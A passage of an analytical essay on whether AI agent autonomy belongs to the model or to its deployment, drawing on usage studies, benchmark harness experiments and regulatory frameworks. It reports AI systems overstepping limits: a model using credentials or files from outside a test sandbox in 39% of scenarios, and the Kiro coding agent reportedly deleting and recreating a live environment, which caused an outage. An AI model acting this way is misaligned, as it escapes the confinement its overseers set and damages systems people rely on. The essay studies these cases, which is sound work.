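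In the third row, Model A finishes 20 more tasks than Model B at both companies, and each model finishes 30 more tasks at the first company than at the second. People could then call Model A more autonomous without naming a company, but they would need to know the company to predict how much help the model will need. In the fourth row, Model A needs less help at the first company and Model B needs less at the second. Which model is more autonomous then depends on the company, and which company lets agents work more independently depends on the model.

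The trial would be pointless if a company required approval for every command, because every model would score zero regardless of its abilities, as the supervised copy of the coding agent would. A fair test has to let the agent take some actions without approval. Even then, somebody who thinks autonomy is an intrinsic ability could say that a low-scoring agent has the ability but its working arrangement keeps it from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. So the second row would show that knowing about the ability is little help in predicting what agents do at work, but it would not prove that the ability does not exist.

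### How people use Claude Code

The largest published record of agents at work is a study that Anthropic released in February 2026. It uses a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, along with sessions from Claude Code. The sample covers many kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the actions into complete jobs. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that data covers only one product.

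For Claude Code, the main measure is the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, so the growth came from a small minority of turns.

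People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. People who approve every command have little reason to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, but once they stop approving commands, they have to interrupt to change anything. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the experienced users were moving from operator towards consultant. Whether the agent became more autonomous depends on whether autonomy is measured by how often users approve actions beforehand or by how often they interrupt.

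The agent's own behaviour also limited how long it worked. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get approval in 11%, to get test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, and because it lacked a password or other access in 12%. A company could prevent many of the stops in the last two groups by giving the agent more access, without changing the model. It is unclear whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Anthropic trains its models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but features of the product may have prompted some of the stops.

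Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of each action in the sample from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders 7.6, while repairs to live websites averaged 4.8. Like Bradshaw and colleagues' thermostat, an agent can work with very little direction if its job is simple enough. But people were involved less often in highly complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

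The study covers only Anthropic's models, and half of the sampled actions were software engineering. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking most of it by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so people were probably involved less often than reported. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests. The turn lengths come only from interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that other software starts when nobody is present. During the study period, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users may have approved every command only because they had not changed the setting.

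### Whether smooth growth rules out better models

Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the only reason the longest turns grew, because turn lengths rose smoothly across model releases instead of jumping with each one. It suggests that people also came to trust the tool and tried more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

The conclusion is probably right, but smooth growth is weak evidence for it. Users do not all change models on the day of a release, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. Even a release that doubled the longest turns could produce gradual growth if users switched to it over three months. A better model may also shorten turns by doing familiar work faster and lengthen them by encouraging people to give it longer jobs, so a real jump in capability could change turn length very little.

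Better evidence is that the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which is hard to explain by a change in capability. Anthropic attributes the drop to a doubling of Claude Code's user base between January and mid-February and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If that is right, a change in who used the agent, and for what, was enough to shorten the longest turns. But a change of users could also have caused some of the earlier growth, and then the longest turns would be weak evidence about whether any particular person gave the agent more freedom. The newsletter Latent Space reports that turns lengthened again when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had taken the absence of such jumps as evidence, and this looks like one, although a single rebound may have other causes.

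A stronger test would compare different users of the same model. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer, using data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale. A typical request from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command, while a typical request from an expert led to 12.

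Each step up the scale still went with 9% more actions per request after the researchers adjusted for model family, month, the user's occupation, and the type and value of the work. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions (1.09⁴), compared with 140% more before the adjustment. So the person seems to affect how far the agent goes on its own even within the same model family, but most of the difference between novices and experts reflects other factors. The ratings are also imperfect, because Claude based them on the same conversations that determined how much work there was to do.

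The experts' results do not quite fit Suchman's account of instructions. Experts framed their requests more precisely, which should have left the agent fewer questions to settle, yet the agent did more between requests. Perhaps a precise request lets an agent work for longer because it settles points that would otherwise make the agent stop. The number of actions an agent takes on its own is therefore different from the number of decisions it makes. In an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In Castelfranchi's terms, the agents had a good deal of executive autonomy and much less motivational autonomy.

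### Why 42 minutes is not a fraction of five hours

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding about half the time. Anthropic cites this estimate alongside its own finding that the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. Their ratio, about one to seven, therefore does not measure how much of its autonomy the boldest users let the model exercise.

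METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent works. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to do a job that would take a person five hours. METR would count it as a five-hour task, and Claude Code would record a 20-minute turn. Anthropic offers a fast mode in which Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If the agent spent the whole turn producing output, fast mode would cut the turn to eight minutes, but the job would be just as hard and the agent would need the same amount of help.

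Turns and tasks also have different boundaries, so a task in which the agent stops three times to ask questions becomes four short turns. A turn may be long because the agent is stuck, and users attributed 17% of their interruptions to slow, hanging or excessive work. METR measures how often an agent succeeds, whereas Anthropic's figures include turns regardless of the quality of the work.

Anthropic nevertheless sees signs of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with an overhang, but equally consistent with models improving during those months and needing less help.

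Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the overhang is smaller than a comparison with METR's hours implies. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI thinks agents still need significant steering, especially on complex work.

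In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that at 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's tests give task lengths, measured in human working time, 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed in the company's real work. The ratio is rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and some of the researchers' requests to the agents may have been impossible. Even if the true ratio were only three, much of the apparent overhang would come from the difference between tidy test tasks and ordinary work, and people would be supervising agents because the agents needed it.

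### Different models in the same set-up

Models can behave very differently under the same restrictions. One test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to confine an agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

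The arrangement cannot explain a twelvefold difference between models in the same sandbox. Skill alone does not explain it either, because the newest model exceeded its limits least often. If a company replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 and kept every permission the same, its agent would probably stay within its limits much more often.

### The same model in different set-ups and tasks

Changing the set-up can also matter a great deal. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the organisation ARC Prize, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. ARC Prize verified both results. A customer whose software resembled the standard set-up would be wrong to expect the perfect score, even if the adapted set-up only revealed an ability the model already had,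 as someone who thinks autonomy is intrinsic could argue.

The kind of task can matter even more. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate between August and mid-October was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A single autonomy grade for OpenAI's agents would not show this difference.

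OpenAI's figures also show that agents completed more tasks without intervention over time. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may have come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. Even if better models account for all of it, the gain of about 22 points in seven months is less than half of the 54-point gap between the two kinds of work.

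### Studies that vary both the model and the set-up

To find out whether the model or the set-up matters more, researchers have to run every model in every set-up, because changing only one doesn't show the effect of the other. Several teams have done this with different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what information a model receives, carries out the actions the model chooses and determines when the work ends. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and both can run other companies' models.

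To find how much each part contributes, the researchers split each score into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness and an interaction:

*score* = *μ* + *α*(model) + *β*(harness) + *γ*(model, harness)

The interaction *γ* is what remains of a score after accounting for the averages of the model and the harness. It is large when a harness suits some models better than others. The last row of the invented table is an example, with companies in place of harnesses. The overall average *μ* is 60. Both models also average 60, so *α* is zero. The first company averages 65 and the second 55, so *β* is 5 and −5 respectively. We would therefore expect Model A to score 65 at the first company, but it scores 80, so *γ* is 15. For the other three scores in the row, *γ* is 15 or −15.

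Squaring these effects gives 0 for the model, 25 for the company and 225 for the interaction, or shares of 0%, 10% and 90%. A small share for the model does not necessarily mean that the model is unimportant. Its share here is zero, yet either company would lose 30 tasks in every 100 by choosing the wrong model. In the third row, the interaction is zero, the model's share is 31% and the company's is 69%.

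In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, or 8,025 attempts in total. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient records and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12% and the interaction between the two for another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs. The harness mattered most when agents had to search long records, where it and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

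*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models, each run in three harnesses, on 642 programming tasks. The model explained 2.65% of the variation in results, the harness 0.29% and the interaction between them 0.36%. Differences between tasks explained 31.7%, and the remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task.

These shares are very different from those Wang and colleagues found, mainly because Dan and colleagues analysed each success or failure separately, whereas Wang and colleagues first averaged the scores over many tasks. Averaging removes the differences between tasks and much of the luck. If we leave out tasks and repeated runs, the model accounts for about 80% of the remaining variation among the programming agents and 71% among the medical ones. The harness and the interaction split the rest about equally in both studies.

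These results suggest that the model matters more than the harness, but the shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Of the three models in the programming study, Inkling came last in every harness. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had similar scores and changed places in one harness, though by less than the margin of error. Without Inkling, the model's share would have been much smaller. The tasks were also too easy to reveal much, since even Inkling solved at least 84% of them in every harness. The harness had a clearer effect on the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used. Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task in one harness as in another.

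Real results can resemble the third and fourth rows of the invented table. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) quotes public leaderboard scores for agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, each in the same two harnesses. The table lists those scores alongside the success rates of two models on the browser tasks that Wang and colleagues used.

| Test | Model | One harness | Another harness |
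| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% in SWE-Agent | 34% in HAL Generalist |
| Public leaderboard | GPT-5 | 46% in SWE-Agent | 12% in HAL Generalist |
| Browser tasks | GPT-OSS-120B | 26% in Claude Code | 0% in Codex |
| Browser tasks | Gemma4-26B | 10% in Claude Code | 11% in Codex |

On the leaderboard, both models lost 34 points when the harness changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in both harnesses. The harness therefore mattered more than the choice between these models. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B did better than Gemma4-26B in Claude Code but worse in Codex, although OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS-120B and Codex. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have stopped early in Codex, where it used only 100,000 tokens per task, compared with about 4.1 million in Claude Code. However, there were only 24 browser tasks, and the results in Claude Code varied considerably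 from run to run.

Flips like this may be uncommon. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which pools several benchmarks, attributes only about 0.9% of the total variance to the interaction between model and harness. Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of a harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching harnesses changed one model's score on retail tasks by 27 percentage points, but each condition had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks.

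### Persistence, and stronger models

Most of these experiments measure whether an agent succeeds, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to how long it works by itself. Wang and colleagues also measured persistence, using a harness they built so that they could switch off one feature at a time. One feature was a planning tool that kept a list of unfinished steps in front of the model. Without it, the median number of steps GPT-OSS-120B took on browser tasks fell from 176.5 to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 percentage points. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded about as often on those tasks with or without the tool.

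The harness also affected whether agents finished at all. On calculations and searches of patient records, the share of attempts in which a model gave an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only two to six points. When an agent gives no answer, somebody else has to do the work, so the harness may contribute more to independence than the overall scores suggest.

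Stronger models may depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on a test of repairing real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. The newer Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. One harness that worked well with Opus 4.5 has only about 100 lines of code.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reached a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither model's time horizon differed significantly from its time horizon in one of METR's own general-purpose harnesses, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had designed Claude Code and Codex specifically for their own models. But GPT-6.2 Astra, a much newer model, still gained almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from an adapted set-up. A good harness may help most when a task is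 near the limit of what a model can do, and little once the task is easy.

METR also noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex with nobody present, sometimes ended its work by offering to do more if the user wanted. Usually a person is there to answer. None of the harness experiments included a person, so they varied only the software around the model. The records from Anthropic and OpenAI include people, but the companies did not assign models or supervisors at random. No published experiment yet shows how much of an agent's independence comes from the model and how much from the person supervising it.

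The number of agents each person runs may matter as much as how the person chooses to supervise them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise could have given each hour of an agent's work only about 19 minutes of attention. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours than the staff worked, so the staff could have watched every agent all the time.

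## Which account serves law and oversight better

Anyone who writes a rule about autonomous machines has to decide whether it applies to a model wherever people use it, to a product built on the model, to a particular deployment, or to a person or company that must answer for the results. This choice affects whether the rule distinguishes the supervised copy of the coding agent, which waits for approval before each command, from the overnight copy, which works alone until morning.

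| What the rule applies to | How it treats the two copies | Who can apply it | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Alike | The developer, before release | Permissions and supervision |
| The product | Alike, if users can choose either setting | An outside inspector, before sale | Changes that users make later |
| The deployment | Differently | The organisation that uses the agent | Flaws that every copy of the model shares |
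| The responsible party | Alike or differently, depending on who runs each copy | Courts and licensing authorities | Harm that falls outside everyone's duties |

Rules about models suit the view that autonomy belongs to the machine, while rules about deployments suit the relational view, that it belongs to the arrangement of people and machines. Most real rules mix the two.

### Autonomous weapons

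Governments have argued about this longest in the case of weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon much as Suchman did, by whether it can select and engage targets unaided once activated. Because this definition depends on what the weapon can do, it includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is one whose designers intend it to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

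Officials can apply these definitions to a design before anyone builds it. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. But the directive also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and what is appropriate depends on the weapon, the mission and the battlefield.

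In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began pressing for "meaningful human control", a phrase meant to exclude control that exists only in name. Governments have not agreed on what makes control meaningful. One option is Suchman's test of whether an arrangement lets people remain responsible for what happens.

Suppose a weapon fires only when an operator approves, but its software proposes a new target every five seconds and shows the operator only a red box on a map. The operator has no basis for refusing an attack, so it would be unfair to hold that person responsible if the weapon killed a farmer, and the arrangement fails Suchman's test. An inspector could not discover this from the weapon alone, and would also need to know how quickly targets appear in combat and what else the crew can see.

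After years of UN talks in Geneva, governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They have long disagreed about whether such rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

A weapons treaty will probably need both a definition of the weapons and a standard for how people use them. A ban on every weapon that can select its own targets would include the shipboard guns that navies have relied on for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. If the treaty only required human control, compliance would be hard to verify, because a government could switch a missile to an autonomous mode after the inspectors had left.

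### Thresholds for the model

AI companies set their own rules for models in safety frameworks. A framework lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company promises to have in place when a model reaches them. Some of these capabilities concern autonomy, mainly because models that could do AI research without people might speed up AI development so much that no one could check it.

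Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

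With a threshold like this, a developer can hold back a dangerous model before any customer has it, and one decision covers every copy. The threshold can also apply to a model the developer uses only internally, where outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem. The developer is often the only party with enough access to test a model this early, but it also loses money if it has to delay the model.

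Even these thresholds depend partly on the people and equipment around the machine. OpenAI's threshold compares the company's own researchers with and without the model, so the same model might not meet it at a company with worse tools or less computing power.

Feng and colleagues criticised company thresholds, as they stood in 2024 and early 2025, for depending on whether an agent succeeds alone. Suppose one agent can earn money without help, and another can do so only after a user clicks "approve". A company that counts only unaided success will judge the second agent safer, even though a single click enables it to do the same thing. Developers could address this by testing each model both alone and with small amounts of help.

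According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when officials consider whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. If they do, its provider must manage the risks of the model's autonomous abilities and of its use in agents.

The EU's code of practice for such providers also covers who does this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider has to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider also has to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. But all of these people work for the provider, so when a software company leaves the model running overnight, nobody at that company has a duty under this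 part of the code.

### Certificates for the product

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The issuer would be a third party, perhaps a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the argument. The certificate would be stored with the agent's other data, where developers and other agents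 could read it before deciding to work with the agent.

The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for modifying databases, for example, the earlier tests would not have covered the new situations in which the agent ought to seek approval. For minor changes, the issuer could use a faster procedure.

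Feng and colleagues do not provide a procedure for cases where a user changes the autonomy setting. Lowering it would cause no difficulty, because the certificate covers a maximum level. But if users can switch approvals off, the developer cannot show that the agent stays at L4, where the user approves consequential actions. The agent would need a certificate for L5, where the user only observes. The supervised copy and the overnight copy would then have the same L5 certificate, and a customer could not learn from it how anyone supervises either copy.

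A developer could solve this by selling a version with approvals permanently switched on. A certificate for that version would be informative, though many customers would find the product less useful.

Prompts are harder to deal with. A certificate covers them along with other specifications, so a programmer who tells an agent not to ask people questions has arguably changed a certified specification. That instruction could greatly reduce how often the agent consults a person, but nobody would want a new inspection after every such message.

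### European rules for the deployment

The EU's AI Act defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy", but it does not number the levels. *Recital 12* explains the phrase as meaning that systems act with some independence from human involvement and have some capability to operate without human intervention. The first is close to self-directedness, a machine's freedom to work alone, and the second is close to self-sufficiency, its ability to do so. Joining them with "and" avoids a choice between the two.

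The Act's human-oversight duty depends more clearly on the arrangement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. If the supervised and overnight copies were high-risk systems, they would probably need different measures.

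For the uses that the Act lists, such as recruiting staff or assessing people's credit, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base a system's classification on the purpose that the provider intends, not on the system's autonomy. A provider can't turn a high-risk recruitment tool into a low-risk one just by requiring a person to approve its decisions. The person's role can only help to show that the tool does something narrow or preparatory. The Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so that nobody could avoid the rules by splitting the work between them.

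The Act sensibly doesn't let an approval step change a system's classification, since people often approve by reflex. But under this approach, a recruitment agent that never acts without approval oddly comes under the oversight duty, while an agent that repairs an ordinary company's website all night does not, however much freedom it has. The Act therefore protects people from unfair decisions about their jobs or loans better than it protects them from an agent that deletes the wrong files.

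The duty also does not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the deadline for the listed uses has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the deadline for AI in certain regulated products has moved to August 2, 2028. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has no separate legal category for them.

Some of the Commission's advisers want autonomy to count for more in deciding which AI deployments need safeguards. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission's science and ethics advisers issued a joint statement on November 16, a step the Commission called unusual. They recommended stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Under that recommendation, a website agent that works all night could need safeguards because of how autonomously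 it works, whatever its purpose.

Even when the duty applies, officials will need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether the people in charge notice a problem soon enough to press it.

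### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, and IMDA says this depends mainly on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An organisation can therefore reduce an agent's autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure to follow, without changing the model.

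IMDA advises organisations to require human approval at selected points, especially before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It prefers access controls to written instructions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction not to use a tool, but it cannot use a tool that ordinary software blocks. It also recommends that software block an action by default when the people who should approve it cannot be reached, so the overnight copy would have to leave some jobs until morning.

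The framework gives the example of Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos sorted the requests by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The same agent therefore has three degrees of autonomy within one company, so a single rating would be misleading.

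IMDA suggests checking whether approvers are paying attention by measuring how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may mean that approvers are rubber-stamping or that the agent rarely makes mistakes, so an organisation cannot tell from the rate alone whether supervision has failed. It could learn more by occasionally slipping in a harmful request and seeing whether anyone refuses it.

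The organisation that uses an agent is well placed to apply such rules, because it chooses the permissions and knows who is on duty at night, but it would have difficulty finding a flaw in the model, especially if it bought the agent from someone else. IMDA advises organisations to seek disclosures and contractual guarantees from suppliers, which a large bank may get more easily than a small shop. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

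### Duties under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than Singapore's framework in deciding in advance who will answer for a machine if something goes wrong. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. To pass the Act's self-driving test, the vehicle must also be able to travel this way safely and legally in the places and circumstances its makers intend it for.

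Under the UK Act, whether a vehicle is travelling autonomously depends on how people are involved as well as on the machine, while the safety requirement concerns the machine in a particular setting. SAE International classifies a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even when a test driver is watching the road. Under the Act, the same prototype is not travelling autonomously, because the test driver is ready to intervene at once. It would be travelling autonomously if the test driver got out and nobody else took over the watching.

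The Act assigns duties to three parties. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who must be able to take over when the vehicle gives proper warning. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed the driving offence, and regulators can take action against the company instead. But the user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. A *licensed operator* must oversee any journey that needs no user-in-charge.

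The Act assigns these duties according to the role a person still has, not by SAE level, although the two roughly correspond. A Level 2 feature fails the self-driving test because the driver has to watch the road. A Level 3 feature can pass with a user-in-charge. A Level 4 feature may or may not need one. A feature that drives only on motorways needs somebody who can drive after the exit, while a driverless taxi can finish its trip alone.

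The British scheme is the clearest answer to the worry that a relational account leaves nobody responsible, because lawmakers defined autonomy partly by what people are doing and still named a responsible company. But their task was easier than regulating coding agents. A car's job is to drive, and an authority can specify the roads on which a feature may operate, whereas an agent may repair a website one night and reorganise a customer database the next. The scheme is also unfinished. In June 2025 the government aimed to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027.

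Organisations could still apply part of the idea to agents. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity and linking that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If companies linked each agent to a person or department, someone would know before the night shift that they were accountable for the overnight copy.

### Blame for an agent's mistakes

Critics of the relational view worry that if autonomy belongs to a whole arrangement, everyone in it can blame somebody else. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit and colleagues, discusses an agent that wrongly makes a purchase from an airline. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to let an unreliable agent spend money, and the airline could have insisted on confirmation from a human. Each can blame the others,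 and in the worst case the party held responsible could not reasonably have prevented the mistake.

The critics also object that a developer can test a model before release but cannot test the thousands of offices that have not yet bought it. If a regulator says only that autonomy depends on the arrangement, the developer has no standard to meet at release.

Defenders of the relational view worry instead that the more a law treats autonomy as a property of the machine, the more easily the people who chose its permissions can blame it for the damage. For example, a company could let a highly rated agent run its payroll without limits or supervision, then point to the rating when wages go missing.

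A dispute at Amazon shows that a company can also use the arrangement to excuse the machine. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, went down after an engineer used Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Two months later the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

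Amazon called the event brief and very limited. According to TechTarget, the company said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon told the trade publication CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It also disputed the newspaper's report of a second outage. So Amazon confirms the interruption and the faulty permissions, but the account of what Kiro decided comes from anonymous sources.

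According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it. Kiro therefore had the engineer's permissions, which were broader than those of lower-ranking staff, and could make the change without anyone else's approval. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes Amazon as calling the problem "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

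That sentence makes sense only if autonomy is a property of the tool. On the relational view, permissions are a large part of what makes an agent autonomous, so a mistake in access control is an autonomy issue. Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame its product.

If the employees' account is right, the permissions and the agent's decision both contributed. Narrower permissions would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and a more cautious model with the same permissions might have repaired it instead. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The permissions did make that possible, but this does not show that an engineer working by hand would have been equally likely to delete everything and start again.

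Company thresholds would not have prevented the outage, because an agent can delete the wrong thing without being able to automate AI research. A certificate based on Kiro's default behaviour might have been misleading. Amazon says Kiro normally asks for authorisation before every action, but it reportedly made this change without a second person's approval.

Singapore's IMDA says that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That rule would not have helped either, because Kiro had exactly the engineer's authority and the engineer had too much. IMDA's other advice, to give agents the least access they need and to require approval before they delete data permanently, fits the case much better.

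Customers knew whom to complain to whichever explanation was right, because Amazon built the tool, employed the engineer, set the permissions and ran the service. If a small business had bought Kiro and lost its own website, Amazon could have blamed the business's permissions and the business could have blamed Kiro's decision. The critics have this kind of dispute in mind. Calling autonomy relational does not resolve it, and neither does calling it intrinsic, because a court would still have to decide whether the business was careless. Duties agreed beforehand, as in the UK Act, would help under either account.

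### Approval for every action

Anthropic advises governments against responding to accidents of this type by requiring a person to approve every action. It argues that such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, because experienced users already tend to supervise agents by interrupting them. It thinks rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

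Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the agent it studied, and customers may use an agent more if they don't have to approve each step. Its evidence also covers what users do rather than how much harm results. Experienced users might interrupt more often and still miss the serious mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release, whereas checking an agent's legal or medical work may take as much expertise as doing it.

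The advice still seems broadly right. IMDA, which does not sell coding agents, also concludes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and warns that constant approval requests tire people out. Its view isn't wholly independent of the industry, since it revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. But a person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands is likely to be less alert when a dangerous one appears.

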